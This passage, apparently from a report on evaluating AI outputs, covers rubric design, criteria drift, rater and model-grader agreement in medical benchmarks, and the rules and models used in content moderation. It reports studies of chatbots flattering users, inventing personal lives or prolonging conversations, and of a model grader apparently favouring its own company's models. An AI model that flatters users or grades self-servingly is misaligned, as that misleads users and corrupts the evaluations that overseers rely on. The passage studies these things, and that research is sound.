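| Percent agreement | 72% | 98% | 90% |
| Kappa | 0.38 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Share of labels that are "met" | 34% | 9% | 37% |
| Doctor's 20 answers that both raters caught | 11 | 3 | 17 |

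Version 2 has the highest agreement but is the worst criterion. Few chatbots state outright that waiting is safe, so the raters have little to disagree about, and 17 of the doctor's 20 answers are not penalized. Its kappa is also unstable because it depends on so few "met" labels. If the second rater had marked "met" for one more answer that the first had not, kappa would have fallen to 0.78.

The fall in "met" labels from 34% to 9% is a warning sign, but the second batch might have contained better answers. To find out, the developer can relabel the first batch with version 2 and read every answer whose label changed. If most of them are answers like "see the doctor in the morning if he's comfortable", the revision has narrowed the meaning. The doctor's answers are a stronger check because the doctor chose them without using the rubric.

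Narrowing can be the right choice. Version 2 would suit the rubric with the three-level urgency scale, because that scale already gives fewer points to answers that treat waiting as acceptable. But in the original rubric, the "if you can" answer would keep all 5 points for urgency and lose no points.

In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026), raters judged whether the basis of a chatbot's reply was "principled" or a "capitulation", and their agreement fell short of the target kappa of 0.7. The researchers then required a supporting quotation for every "principled" label, made "capitulation" the default in unclear cases, and added a category for borderline cases that leaned towards capitulation. Kappa rose to 0.74 for one chatbot and 0.72 for another.

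The paper acknowledges that the new rubric is stricter about which replies count as "principled", and treats its rate of capitulation as a lower bound. But the rate seems more likely to be too high, because a rule that labels unclear cases as "capitulation" makes capitulation look more common.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports an experiment in which crowdworkers labelled the same 20 texts, using either the original guidelines or a clearer version with more examples, assigned at random. With the clearer version, the chance that two randomly drawn labels for the same text would differ fell from 0.42 to 0.29. Agreement with the researchers' three coders rose only from 60% to 66%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.167). The clearer guidelines made the crowdworkers more consistent, but there is only weak evidence that they made the labels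 more accurate.

### Criteria drift

Developers often don't know what they want until they have seen many outputs, unlike the doctor in the example, who could recognise a dangerous answer when they saw one. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, named this problem "criteria drift": people need criteria to grade outputs, but grading the outputs changes their criteria.

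They observed it while testing EvalGen, a tool that suggests yes/no criteria, has the user grade some outputs as good or bad, and selects the automatic checks that best match those grades. Nine practitioners who had experience building on language models used the tool for up to 40 minutes each. Their main task was to evaluate how well GPT-3.5 Turbo picked out well-known people and things from 100 tweets. The model could list up to three per tweet and had to leave out hashtags.

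Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them had a criterion that everything the model picked out should be a proper noun. At first they failed any output that broke this rule, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. Participants also interpreted the hashtag rule differently. If a tweet contained "#Nike", one didn't want Nike in the output at all, while another wanted it without the hash sign. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

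Adding a criterion for a newly discovered failure makes the rubric more complete, but relaxing a requirement from "all" to "most" after seeing what the model produces may either correct an unreasonable demand or just lower the standard to what the model can manage. If it just lowers the standard, scores rise even though the outputs are no better. A developer could ask someone who hasn't seen the outputs whether the relaxed rule would still serve users.

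Other small studies have found much the same. One of the eight practitioners interviewed for *Human-Centered Design Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Pan, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2024) struggled to write criteria for news headlines before seeing any. In *MetricMate*, Gebreegziabher, Chiang and colleagues gave six people the same 50 exchanges with a hospital chatbot. One wrote a criterion against sympathetic small talk, while two others counted such talk as a strength. More grading might have helped each of them state their view more clearly, but it would not necessarily have led them to agree.

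Later tools are designed to make use of drift. Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Keeping Score?*, observed drift again among 12 practitioners and built Attune, a tool that has a language model compare items in pairs and then derives scores and criteria from the comparisons. Users can edit the criteria or correct individual scores, and their corrections become a test set that stays fixed through later revisions. Some researchers also update rubrics while a model is training.

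Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria ever fully settle, because new outputs raise new questions, but their sessions were too short to test this. *EvidenceOutcomes* suggests that changes may at least become smaller. It settled on "version 1" of its guidelines after 132 abstracts and revised them again after labelling 368 more, but one of the three late changes concerned only the word "or" in phrases like "grade 3 or worse".

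### Labels from different versions

Whenever a criterion changes, old and new labels may no longer measure the same thing. Suppose a developer tested one model with version 1 of the waiting criterion and its successor with version 2. The share of answers penalized could fall from 34% to 9% even if both models gave identical advice. Mixing labels from both versions in one training set would also be a mistake, because "if he seems comfortable" would count as an error in some examples and not in others.

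The developer therefore needs to know which version produced each label, a rule that *Guidelines for the Annotation and Visualization of Legal Argumentation Structures* (2026) states. *PrionNER* (2026), a dataset of medical terms, shows why it helps to keep the early labels too. Under the first rules, raters did not label "brain" as a part of the body, but under the final rules they did. The researchers updated the whole training set to match the final rules but had not kept each rater's original labels, so they could not formally compare the two raters.

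Relabelling everything is the safest solution but takes the most work, though the developer can sometimes skip part of it. For example, any answer that meets version 2 of the waiting criterion should also meet version 3, which is broader, so only the "not met" answers need relabelling. Here that would save only 9% of the work. The developer could do less work by relabelling a random sample under both versions and reporting how much the scores change.

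In *Let Guidelines Guide You*, Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues (2024) avoid some relabelling by having raters record which guideline applies to each item and converting the guidelines to labels later. If the raters of the fall answers had recorded "states that waiting is safe" and "allows waiting on a condition" separately, the developer could calculate the labels for version 2 or version 3 from the same records.

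Recording which guideline applies to each sentence takes longer than assigning a label directly. In a test with 200 sentences, it took raters about 150 minutes per 100 sentences, compared with 60 for direct labelling. The raters who recorded guidelines also agreed less about which guideline applied (alpha of 0.29 and 0.39 in two batches) than about the label that followed from it (0.46 and 0.58). People can reach the same label for different reasons, which can't be seen from ordinary agreement figures.

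Relabelling takes little effort with a model grader, but the grader and its prompt become part of the version. *Who Drifted* (2026) simulates a silent change by adding stricter instructions to a grader's prompt, including "when torn between two adjacent scores always choose the lower". Scores from before and after the change are not comparable, even though the model and the rubric stay the same. Hasanbeig and colleagues freeze each accepted rubric and store a hash of it, a short code that can be used to detect any later edit. A developer could do the same for the grader's prompt and record the exact model.

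Human raters can change their standards even when the guidelines stay the same. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers to rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. One idea appeared in both rounds without the participants knowing. The intraclass correlation between a person's two ratings of it was only 0.59. The average rating rose by 0.44 points on a 0-to-10 scale, although this could be due to chance.

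Between the rounds, Zhang and colleagues adjusted their AI system to choose ideas that matched the first set of ratings. The new ideas seemed to score better, but the improvement disappeared once they allowed for the change in the repeated idea's ratings. The hidden checks in essay scoring work similarly, and a developer can copy them by mixing a few old answers into every new batch. Using several old answers would be better than using one, because a single person's rating of a single answer is unstable.

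## How well people and model graders agree

Clear guidelines and training reduce disagreement between raters but never eliminate it. HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of medical conversations, provides an unusually large record of this disagreement. To check the benchmark's model grader, physicians judged whether chatbot answers met 34 criteria that each apply to many conversations. A case is one answer judged on one criterion.

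Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, reanalysed these 60,896 judgments, which 186 physicians made on 29,511 cases. The physicians said "met" 77% of the time and disagreed on 22.5% of cases. If they had said "met" equally often but independently of each other, they would have disagreed on about 35%, so kappa is roughly 0.37. Disagreement varied little by topic. It was 19% for answers that needed to express the right amount of uncertainty, 26% for emergency referrals like the fall example, and 30% for conversations where the model should ask for more information.

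### Where the variation comes from

Borgohain and Mariathas wanted to know whether strict physicians, troublesome criteria or something else caused the disagreement. They treated each label as a 1 or a 0 and fitted a model with this form:

label = overall average + physician effect + criterion effect + remainder

The physician effect is how much more or less often one physician says "met" than the others. The criterion effect is how much more or less often answers meet one criterion than the others. The researchers then estimated how much of the variation in labels comes from each part.

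| Part | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Remainder | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The physicians' small share means that few were much stricter or more lenient than the rest. Seven stood out, but removing their judgments lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. A physician could still be strict on one criterion and lenient on another, and these differences would cancel out in this model. When the researchers added an effect for each combination of physician and criterion, it accounted for about half of what had been the criterion's share. So physicians seem to differ more in how they read particular criteria than in how strict they are overall.

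The 15.8% reflects differences in how often answers meet each criterion, not how often physicians disagree about it. If nearly every answer met one criterion and hardly any met another, this share would be large even if the physicians never disagreed. In a separate model of disagreement, the criterion accounted for only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation, depending on the method. Criteria with more evaluative wording produced slightly more disagreement, but wording and length together explained about 1% of the variation. This is weak evidence against rewriting criteria in general, because physicians had already agreed on these 34, and badly written criteria could well cause more disagreement.

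### What the remainder may contain

Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the remainder as noise, meaning unwanted variation in judgment. But their statistical model has no term for the case, so the remainder also includes real differences between answers. For example, if two physicians both agree that answer A about the father's fall advises urgent assessment and that answer C does not, the difference between the two answers still counts towards the remainder.

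The disagreement rate gives a rough idea of how much of the remainder is disagreement. When two raters disagree on 22% of cases, the variance within cases is half of that, or 0.11, which is about 60% of the total variance of 0.18. The physician effect and the remainder together make up 84% of the total, so at least a quarter of the remainder probably reflects differences between answers that both physicians noticed.

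The rest could have two main causes. A physician may have a lasting personal view of a particular case, perhaps because they once missed a similar injury, or the same physician might label the case differently on another day. The researchers could not separate these causes because no physician in the data judged the same case twice. They point to a study in which pathologists looked at the same breast biopsies twice. For atypia, a borderline category of abnormal cells, pathologists repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that such inconsistency might account for 20–40% of the remainder in HealthBench, but this is a guess based on an especially difficult kind of diagnosis.

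Another limitation is that exactly two physicians judged 94% of the cases, so nearly every disagreement is one against one. Two randomly chosen physicians would split 18% of the time over an answer that 90% of physicians would mark "met", and 50% of the time over an answer that only half would. We therefore can't tell from a single split whether physicians in general are evenly divided or mostly agree, and half of the evenly contested answers would look unanimous.

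Borgohain and Mariathas found no good way to predict which cases need more raters. They measured predictions with AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions. A model that used features such as the length of the answer scored 0.58, and models that used a numerical representation of the full text scored slightly below 0.5. Medical specialty did not help either. Physicians disagreed more about middling answers than about clearly good ones, but this is partly automatic, because the researchers used the same physicians' labels to measure an answer's quality.

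A developer could learn more by giving some cases to ten physicians and showing each physician a few cases twice. If physicians often contradicted themselves, averaging ratings from more physicians would help. If each physician was consistent but they disagreed with each other, someone would have to decide which view the benchmark should follow.

### Missing context and medical uncertainty

The clearest cause of disagreement was missing information. In a separate exercise, physicians had classified some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Uncertainty was "reducible" if more context or clearer wording from the user would remove it, and "irreducible" if medicine has no firm answer.

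| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Disagreement | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | – |
| Irreducible only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82–1.25) |
| Any reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13–3.06) |

The odds of disagreement are the share of cases with disagreement divided by the share without it. They were 0.39 for conversations with reducible uncertainty and 0.15 for those with none, an odds ratio of 2.55.

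Physicians probably disagree because they fill in missing facts differently. The user in the fall example does not say whether the father was often confused before he fell. One physician might picture a man with dementia who is confused every evening, and another a man who was lucid at lunch. They would then disagree about whether "keep an eye on him" is acceptable, even though they might agree if they pictured the same patient. When the medical evidence itself is unclear, both physicians know this and can agree that a good answer should admit it. The study did not ask physicians for their reasons, so it doesn't test this explanation.

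The comparison was also observational, so conversations with missing context may differ in other ways, such as their topics or the criteria that apply to them. A second classification supports the result, with physicians disagreeing on 35.3% of cases that lacked enough context and 25.8% of cases that had enough. But the type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and physicians still disagreed on 13% of cases with no uncertainty.

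Borgohain and Mariathas recommend adding the missing information to test conversations. That would probably raise agreement, but real users often leave out important facts, and a benchmark without such messages wouldn't test how models handle them. A developer could instead leave the message unchanged and tell the raters what to assume about the patient. Raters can judge some criteria without the missing facts. For example, they can judge "Asks about blood thinners" without knowing whether the father takes them.

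### Model graders compared with people

On two medical benchmarks, model graders agreed with clinicians about as well as clinicians agreed with each other, though the clinicians did not agree very well. HealthBench's own grader, GPT-4.1, had a macro F1 of 0.709 against physicians' labels, while the physicians' macro F1 against each other ranged from 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the theme. On MedHELM, which used Likert scales, the intraclass correlation was 0.47 between a panel of model graders and clinicians, and 0.43 between clinicians.

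*EUDAIMONIA*, which tests whether chatbots flatter users, pretend to be human or encourage dependence, is a better test because its human raters agreed more. The kappas mentioned earlier, 0.76 between people and 0.71 between the model grader and people, came from a study of 90 answers with Claude Opus 4.6 as the grader. In a second study of 180 new answers, 20 for each of nine forbidden behaviours, the gap was wider, with kappas of 0.73 between people and 0.65 between the grader and people. Two other models agreed with people less when using the same rubrics, with kappas of 0.59 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.44 for GPT-5.4.

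The second study also shows where the graders went wrong. This table gives percent agreement for some of the behaviours:

| Behaviour | Two people | Claude Opus 4.6 and a person | Gemini 3.1 Pro and a person | GPT-5.4 and a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing a personal life | 95% | 97.5% | 87.5% | 92.5% |
| Expressing emotions | 85% | 92.5% | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| Prolonging the conversation | 95% | 82.5% | 77.5% | 57.5% |
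| Deferring to the user | 80% | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Flattering the user | 90% | 70% | 65% | 65% |
| All nine behaviours | 86.7% | 82.2% | 79.4% | 71.7% |

A chatbot's claim to have a body or a childhood is plainly invented, and the model graders recognised such claims nearly as well as people did. To recognise flattery, a grader has to decide how much praise the user's message deserved. People agreed about flattery 90% of the time, so the criterion was not too vague to use, but all three model graders were at least 20 percentage points lower. The figures for single behaviours are rough, because 90% here means 18 of 20 answers. The human raters also belonged to the research group, and outsiders might have agreed less.

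The rubrics may have favoured Claude Opus 4.6, because the researchers revised the wording until that model's verdicts matched their own reading of each requirement. Other models may have applied the same wording differently. Of the answers tested for prolonging the conversation, GPT-5.4 labelled 79% as doing so and Claude Opus 4.6 labelled 49%.

This difference in strictness hardly affected how the tested chatbots ranked, and the rankings from any two graders had a Spearman correlation of at least 0.96. But the difference changed the scores a lot. Claude Opus 5.5 broke the rules in 28.5% of checks when Claude Opus 4.6 graded it, and in 41.2% when GPT-5.4 did. A developer could use either grader to find the better of two chatbots, but would need to name the grader when promising that a chatbot breaks the rules less than 30% of the time.

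The researchers also checked whether Claude Opus 4.6 favoured models from its own company, Anthropic. Compared with GPT-5.4, it was 5.6 points more lenient towards Anthropic's models than towards the others. Part of that difference probably isn't favouritism, because Claude Opus 4.6 was also relatively lenient towards other companies' models that broke few rules. About 4 points remained unexplained for the Claude Opus models.

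### When the criterion contains the answer

Model graders agree with people much more often when they have detailed criteria and the relevant facts. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduced PhysAssistBench, in which a model helps a doctor by searching a patient's records and questioning a simulated patient. For each reply, a grader receives the facts from the records and a list of yes/no items. The items cover whether the reply reports the right values, interprets them correctly, takes account of the earlier conversation and avoids inventing facts.

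The grader, GPT-5.4 mini, gave the same label as a human annotator on 95.4% of 3,864 items. Agreement was above 91% for every type of task and item, in English and Chinese. The tested model passed about 70% of items. Two raters who passed items at random at that rate would agree 58% of the time, so kappa would be about 0.89. That is far higher than in *EUDAIMONIA*, although this grader was a smaller model.

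Some features of the study make a high figure more likely. The eight annotators, who were AI and language researchers rather than physicians, had already checked and corrected the items, and all the replies came from one model, GLM-5. Du and colleagues give no figure for agreement between two annotators, so it is unclear whether a person would have done better than the model grader. The result mainly shows that a small model can check a reply against a known answer. A physician would have to judge whether the items cover what a doctor needs.

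### When people disagree

In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, professional script writers wrote dialogues, such as one in which a customer cancels a subscription, and several models suggested the next line. Five people compared each suggestion with the writer's own line, rating how similar the content and style were and whether the suggestion was a reasonable reply. The average kappa between raters was only 0.33.

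The researchers sorted the items by how many of the five people gave the same rating, then checked how often a model grader matched the most common rating.

| Human agreement | Grader with yes/no labels | Grader with a five-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Two of five | 0.755 | 0.34 |
| Three or four of five | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| All five | 0.93 | 0.63 |

The model graders did worse where people disagreed, but the most common rating is also a weaker standard when only two people chose it. The table doesn't show whether a grader that gave a different rating made a mistake or held a minority opinion.

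Asking the graders to explain their labels helped little, if at all. With explanations, the yes/no scores were 0.72, 0.78 and 0.92. Giving the graders the human raters' instructions worked less well than using prompts written specially for a model. Guidelines that people understand may therefore need rewriting for a model grader, without changing what the criteria mean.

### Consistent mistakes

Developers can easily check whether a model grader gives an answer the same score each time, but a grader that does could be repeating the same mistake. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* tested this with Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, two models small enough to run on an ordinary computer. Using a written rubric, each model gave three scores from 0 to 100 to each of the 300 answers that nine people had rated.

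| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the people's average | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Typical distance from the people's average | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average score compared with people's | 23.0 points higher | 9.5 points higher |

Llama graded more consistently than the other model but less accurately. Its scores correlated with people's scores at 0.59 for factual questions but only 0.03 for mathematics answers. Perhaps it could not distinguish right mathematics answers from wrong ones and gave them all similar marks. The two models' scores correlated with each other at 0.53, well above either model's overall correlation with people's scores, so they shared some mistakes.

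Human disagreement can't explain these results, because the nine people agreed almost perfectly. But all the answers came from GPT-2, a very weak model by current standards, and both graders date from 2024. Stronger graders would surely come closer to the human scores.

A stronger grader can still be more consistent than accurate. In *iRULER*, Bai, Muller and colleagues (2026) built a writing tool in which GPT-4.1 scores a draft against a rubric and suggests changes. To test the scores, they had the model grade 640 essays by English learners five times each. For the total score, agreement between the five runs was 0.95 (Krippendorff's alpha), while agreement between their average and expert scores was 0.68 (quadratic weighted kappa). For the essays' content, the figures were 0.82 and 0.52.

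When nearly all of a model grader's runs agree, averaging them gains little, and a developer would do better to spend the money on comparing some of the scores with people's.

### Whether the rubric helps a model grader

A model grader has already learned a good deal about what people like, so it might give much the same scores without a rubric. Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues at Microsoft tested this in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, using eight datasets that people had already rated on 34 criteria in all. They gave graders one of three prompts. In the first, they asked for a quality score from 1 to 5. In the second, they also named a criterion, such as "logicality". In the third, they added a definition and a description of each score. For example, a story earned a 2 for logicality if one or two things made sense but it was generally very absurd.

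The table shows the average correlation with human ratings:

| Grader | Quality only | Criterion named | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |
| Mistral | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 |

Naming the criterion helped most of the graders. Adding the full rubric helped the two smallest models, made Phi-3 worse and did almost nothing for GPT-4 Turbo, which presumably already had a good enough idea of what "logicality" meant. The full rubric was most useful for criteria about how engaging a text is, such as whether a story contains a surprise. A grader's usual idea of good writing may be a poor guide to these criteria.

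Murugadoss and colleagues also scored texts without a prompt, using perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a model. They treated lower perplexity as better. For criteria about writing quality, perplexity correlated with human ratings at 0.51, compared with 0.44 for graders with prompts. A grader could therefore have done quite well on these criteria by giving familiar-sounding text higher scores, without applying the rubric. To find out whether a grader is using a rubric, a developer needs to test it on answers where the rubric and ordinary good style conflict, such as a fluent answer that tells the user to wait until morning.

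A rubric also can't give a grader knowledge it lacks. GPT-4's scores for logical correctness correlated with people's at 0.68, while those from Llama 3 70B and Phi-3 reached only about 0.34. Only GPT-4 gave low scores to illogical answers, while the other graders mostly rated them very good.

All these models date from 2023 and 2024, so the correlations are out of date, but the general pattern still fits more recent evidence. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested newer graders in 2026, longer prompts improved ratings of toxicity but made almost no difference for sentiment.

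Bai and colleagues found a larger benefit from the rubric. Two expert English tutors scored 96 essays that people had revised with different kinds of AI feedback. Both tutors scored 24 of the essays, and they divided the rest between them. The researchers compared the tutors' scores with those of two model graders. Weighted kappa was 0.88 for the grader with the rubric and 0.76 for the one without it.

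The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The essay grader without a rubric gave one overall score and had no list of criteria, so its prompt was closest to the "quality only" prompt. GPT-4 Turbo also improved noticeably between that prompt and the full rubric, but nearly all the improvement came from naming the criterion. The tutors scored content, organisation, vocabulary and language use, and a grader that didn't know this could easily have given more weight to something else. The essay study doesn't show whether naming those four criteria would have been enough.

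The choice of essays and experts may matter more than the rubric. With a rubric, agreement with experts was 0.68 on the 640 learners' essays and 0.88 on the 96 revised ones, a bigger difference than adding a rubric made. A developer should therefore test a grader on the kind of answers it will score.

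## What content moderation shows about written rules

Social media companies have had to turn vague values into instructions for making decisions at scale. By 2016, Facebook's users were reporting more than a million posts and comments a day, and the company had to decide whether each one could stay up. A moderation policy is much like a rubric with a single label, so the companies' experience shows what happens as the wording gets more detailed.

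Legal theory distinguishes between standards and rules. A standard, such as "remove harmful posts", states a purpose and leaves the details to whoever applies it. A rule, such as "remove posts containing this word", specifies in advance what triggers a decision. Most policies mix the two. In the fall rubric, "appropriately cautious" would be a standard, while "Tells the user to have the father seen in person tonight" is close to a rule.

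The choice between a rule and a standard determines who makes the important decisions. *Bending the Rules* (Keydar, Mor and colleagues, 2026) explains that the person writing a rule makes them beforehand, while a standard leaves them to the person handling the case. Rules take more work to write but less to apply, and people can predict the outcome. But the person writing a rule can't foresee everything, so the rule will cover some harmless cases and miss some harmful ones, and people can learn to stay just inside it. With a standard, the reviewer can handle a new case sensibly, but may also decide it out of prejudice.

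### Facebook's move towards rules

Facebook started with something close to a pure standard, training moderators mainly to take down anything that made them feel bad. By 2009, moderators had a one-page list of things to delete, including Hitler and naked people, but it didn't explain what the items had in common. Most of the moderators were recent American graduates, much like the site's users at the time. Then Facebook gained users around the world and began outsourcing reviews to places such as Hyderabad in India.

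Dave Willner, who joined the moderation team in 2009, replaced the list with about 15,000 words of rules. He wanted a post to get the same decision whoever reviewed it. He later explained that forty college students told to delete all racist speech won't agree about what is racist. He compared the work to technical writing and said that reviewers can reliably delete photos of orange hats but not of ugly clothes.

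A specific rule can lead reviewers to consistent but wrong decisions, because the features it names may not match the harm it is meant to prevent. For threats of violence, Facebook used a test with four parts: time, place, method and target. Reviewers removed a post if it specified any three. Suppose someone jokes to a friend, "I'm going to strangle you at lunch in the canteen tomorrow." The post has all four parts, so reviewers would remove it. If a violent former partner writes, "One day I'll kill you", the post specifies only a target, so it would stay up. Two reviewers would probably agree on both posts, even though both decisions would be wrong.

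Companies usually respond to such mistakes by adding exceptions. In 2007 YouTube took down a video of a man being beaten, then learned that he was an Egyptian protester and that the video documented a human rights abuse. It restored the video and added another exception to its rule against violence. Bullying is harder to cover with a written rule because it depends on the history between two people. Facebook's reviewers couldn't see that history, so they generally removed a post if a private individual reported that it was about them and that they didn't like it. Jud Hoffman, who managed the policy, was sure that people abused this rule to get posts removed.

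Facebook's public policy on hate speech was about 50 words long in 2011, 300 in May 2018 and 1,600 at the end of 2024, according to Keydar and colleagues. Meta, Facebook's parent company, cut it to roughly 1,300 in 2025, saying that its rules had become too complicated to enforce and led it to remove too much. Even the long version included some standards that took judgment to apply, such as allowing people to quote slurs to condemn them if their intention was clear.

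This history explains why Facebook wanted rules, but it includes no figures on how much more often reviewers agreed once they had them.

A prompt-specific rubric avoids part of the problem, because its author only has to anticipate the answers and not the requests as well.

### What Reddit moderators dispute

Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026), in *The Gray Area*, studied how often moderators overrule each other on Reddit, where volunteers run separate communities called subreddits. Their data came from 24 subreddits, many of them political, that had chosen to publish their moderation logs. Over five years, human and automated moderators made 4.3 million decisions to approve or remove about 3.7 million comments. A comment counted as disputed if at least two moderators made conflicting decisions about it.

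Disputed comments account for 13.5% of the decisions, which the paper describes as one in seven cases. Each disputed comment has at least two decisions, so at most about 290,000 comments, or 8% of all comments, can have been disputed. Neither percentage measures inter-rater agreement, because most comments received only one decision and nobody knows how often a second moderator would have disagreed.

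Many disputes arose when people corrected crude software. One bot removed a comment containing the word "entrenched" because the letters "tren" matched a filter for a forbidden topic. A keyword filter is close to a pure rule, and it repeats the same mistake every time those letters appear. In 93% of the disputes where a bot decided first and a person decided last, the person reversed a removal by the bot. The paper gives both 46% and 87% as the share of all disputes that involved bots, so the true share is unclear.

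Reasons were available for about 594,000 comments. Trolling made up almost 10% of the disputed cases and 5% of the undisputed ones. Hate speech, harassment and brigading, in which users of one subreddit go to another to disrupt it, were also more common among disputed cases, while formatting, links and spam were more common among undisputed ones. A moderator can see whether a comment breaks a length limit, but has to infer whether its author is sincere or trolling.

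Moderators who reversed another moderator's decision had been in the role 51 days longer, on average, than the person they overruled. Alipour and colleagues interpret this as experts correcting less experienced colleagues. But newer moderators may also be reluctant to overrule senior ones, in which case the final decision reflects rank as much as skill.

The researchers also gave six language models each subreddit's description and rules and asked them to approve or remove comments. The best model, Llama 70B, had a macro F1 of 0.61 on undisputed comments that only people had handled, and about 0.51 on comments that people had disputed. Guessing would score about 0.50. The models saw each comment without the surrounding conversation, which probably made trolling especially hard to recognise. The researchers also treated the last decision as correct, which is a doubtful standard when moderators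 disagreed.

### Policies as instructions for models

Social media companies are nevertheless giving language models more moderation work. Bernard (2025) reports in *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation* that Meta began using them for second opinions on some content and that TikTok planned to replace some moderators with AI.

*Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025), by a team at Spotify, describes a change in how written moderation policies are used. Previously, people used the policy to label thousands of examples, and engineers trained a model on the labels. Changing the policy could mean relabelling the examples and retraining the model. Now a developer can put the policy in a model's instructions, together with the post to be judged, and change the policy by editing the text. A model grader with a rubric works the same way.

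But under the old method, if a few people misread the policy, their mistakes had little effect among thousands of labels. A model that misreads a sentence in its instructions can repeat the mistake on every post. Palla and colleagues also cite research in which small format changes, such as using bullet points instead of paragraphs, altered models' results.

Willner later ran OpenAI's trust and safety team, and in 2024 he and Samidh Chakrabarti, formerly of Facebook, wrote some advice on the problem. *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification* recommends defining every important term, splitting broad categories into narrow ones, and listing what each category excludes before what it includes. If a hate speech policy does not list the protected groups, a model may overlook gender or treat hobbyists as a protected group. Willner and Chakrabarti admit that the resulting documents are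 tedious to write and hard for people to read. A company might therefore give its human reviewers a different version, and differences between the two texts could then cause people and the model to disagree.

Some models are built to apply whatever policy a developer supplies. One is OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which anyone can download. It takes the policy as input and produces a chain of reasoning along with its classification. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) contrasts it with models such as Google's ShieldGemma, which have fixed categories of harm and need retraining to apply new ones. The paper also presents a model called CoPE, which is small enough to run on a single graphics card and answers only 1 or 0.

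CoPE's training is meant to make the model rely on the written policy. A model can label most hate speech correctly without using the policy, because it has already learned what people tend to find hateful. The researchers therefore gave the same posts contradictory labels under different policies, so that the model could get both labels right only by using the policy. For example, a post that stereotypes a religious group violates a policy against all demeaning remarks but not one that bans only threats of violence.

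For each topic, the researchers wrote a moderately strict policy and four variations, ranging from very permissive to very strict. For some topics they also made smaller changes, such as removing one group from the list of protected groups.

The method needs clear policies, because a vague one would let the model rely on its own judgment. To find unclear wording, the researchers had Claude 3 Opus reword each policy without changing its meaning. A labelling tool based on GPT-4 then applied both versions to the same posts. People read only the posts whose labels differed, and revised the policy to remove the ambiguity. They repeated this until the two sets of labels matched closely, with an F1 above 0.9. A developer could test a rubric in the same way. If a model grader's labels change when "says or implies that waiting is safe" becomes "states or suggests that there is no need to hurry", the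 criterion probably needs clearer wording.

The table compares CoPE with GPT-4o, a much larger general-purpose model. F1 combines the share of flagged posts that break the policy with the share of violations the model finds.

| Topic | CoPE | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 91% | 87% |
| Hate speech, outside dataset | 84% | 84% |
| Incivility | 90% | 75% |
| Sexual content | 89% | 82% |
| Self-harm | 88% | 88% |
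| Harassment | 73% | 30% |

These results are impressive for such a small model, although GPT-4o was already old when the paper came out. The posts and policies in the researchers' own tests were new to CoPE, but the policies were variations on ones it had trained on, and the labels came largely from the GPT-4 tool, with human corrections. The tie on the outside dataset is therefore a better guide to how CoPE compares on unfamiliar material.

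Chakrabarti and colleagues say that their method requires policies that people apply with an F1 of at least 0.9 against each other. However, the procedure they describe checks whether one AI tool labels posts alike under two wordings of a policy, not whether people agree with each other. They also avoided criteria that require a reader to judge an author's intentions or whether a claim is true. CoPE is good evidence that a model can learn to follow rules, but it doesn't show how well a model would apply a standard or recognise the trolling that Reddit's moderators argue about.

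### Whether models follow the stated criterion

Keydar and colleagues argue that language models apply even detailed rules as if they were standards. A model weighs many features of a post at once and applies ideas of harm from its training. It may allow a slur that members of a group use about themselves, or flag a coded antisemitic phrase that the policy never mentions. They call this "rules by the millions", meaning a vast network of tiny, context-specific rules that nobody wrote or can inspect. They worry that users will then no longer be able to learn from a company's published policy how it makes decisions.

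The argument is conceptual, and its main illustration is weak. The illustration is a simplified prompt from online tutorials that asks a model to look for hate speech without defining it. That prompt is already a standard rather than a precise rule, so the model has to use its own judgment. To support the claim, someone would have to give models a precise criterion and show that they depart from it.

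In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) asked four models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to judge the same texts separately on three criteria: whether the text contains offensive language, whether its author has harmful intent, and whether it includes instructions that someone could use to do harm. A question about how to commit murder and get away with it shows harmful intent but includes no instructions, yet Llama 3.1 70B labelled it unsafe on both criteria.

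When the criteria for intent and instructions called for different labels, the models got both labels right only 6% to 53% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. Six of the 16 combinations of model and dataset did worse than the 25% expected from coin tosses. The models often seemed to give both criteria the same label, based on whether the text was bad in general. Measuring accuracy on each criterion separately can hide this, because a label chosen that way will often be correct.

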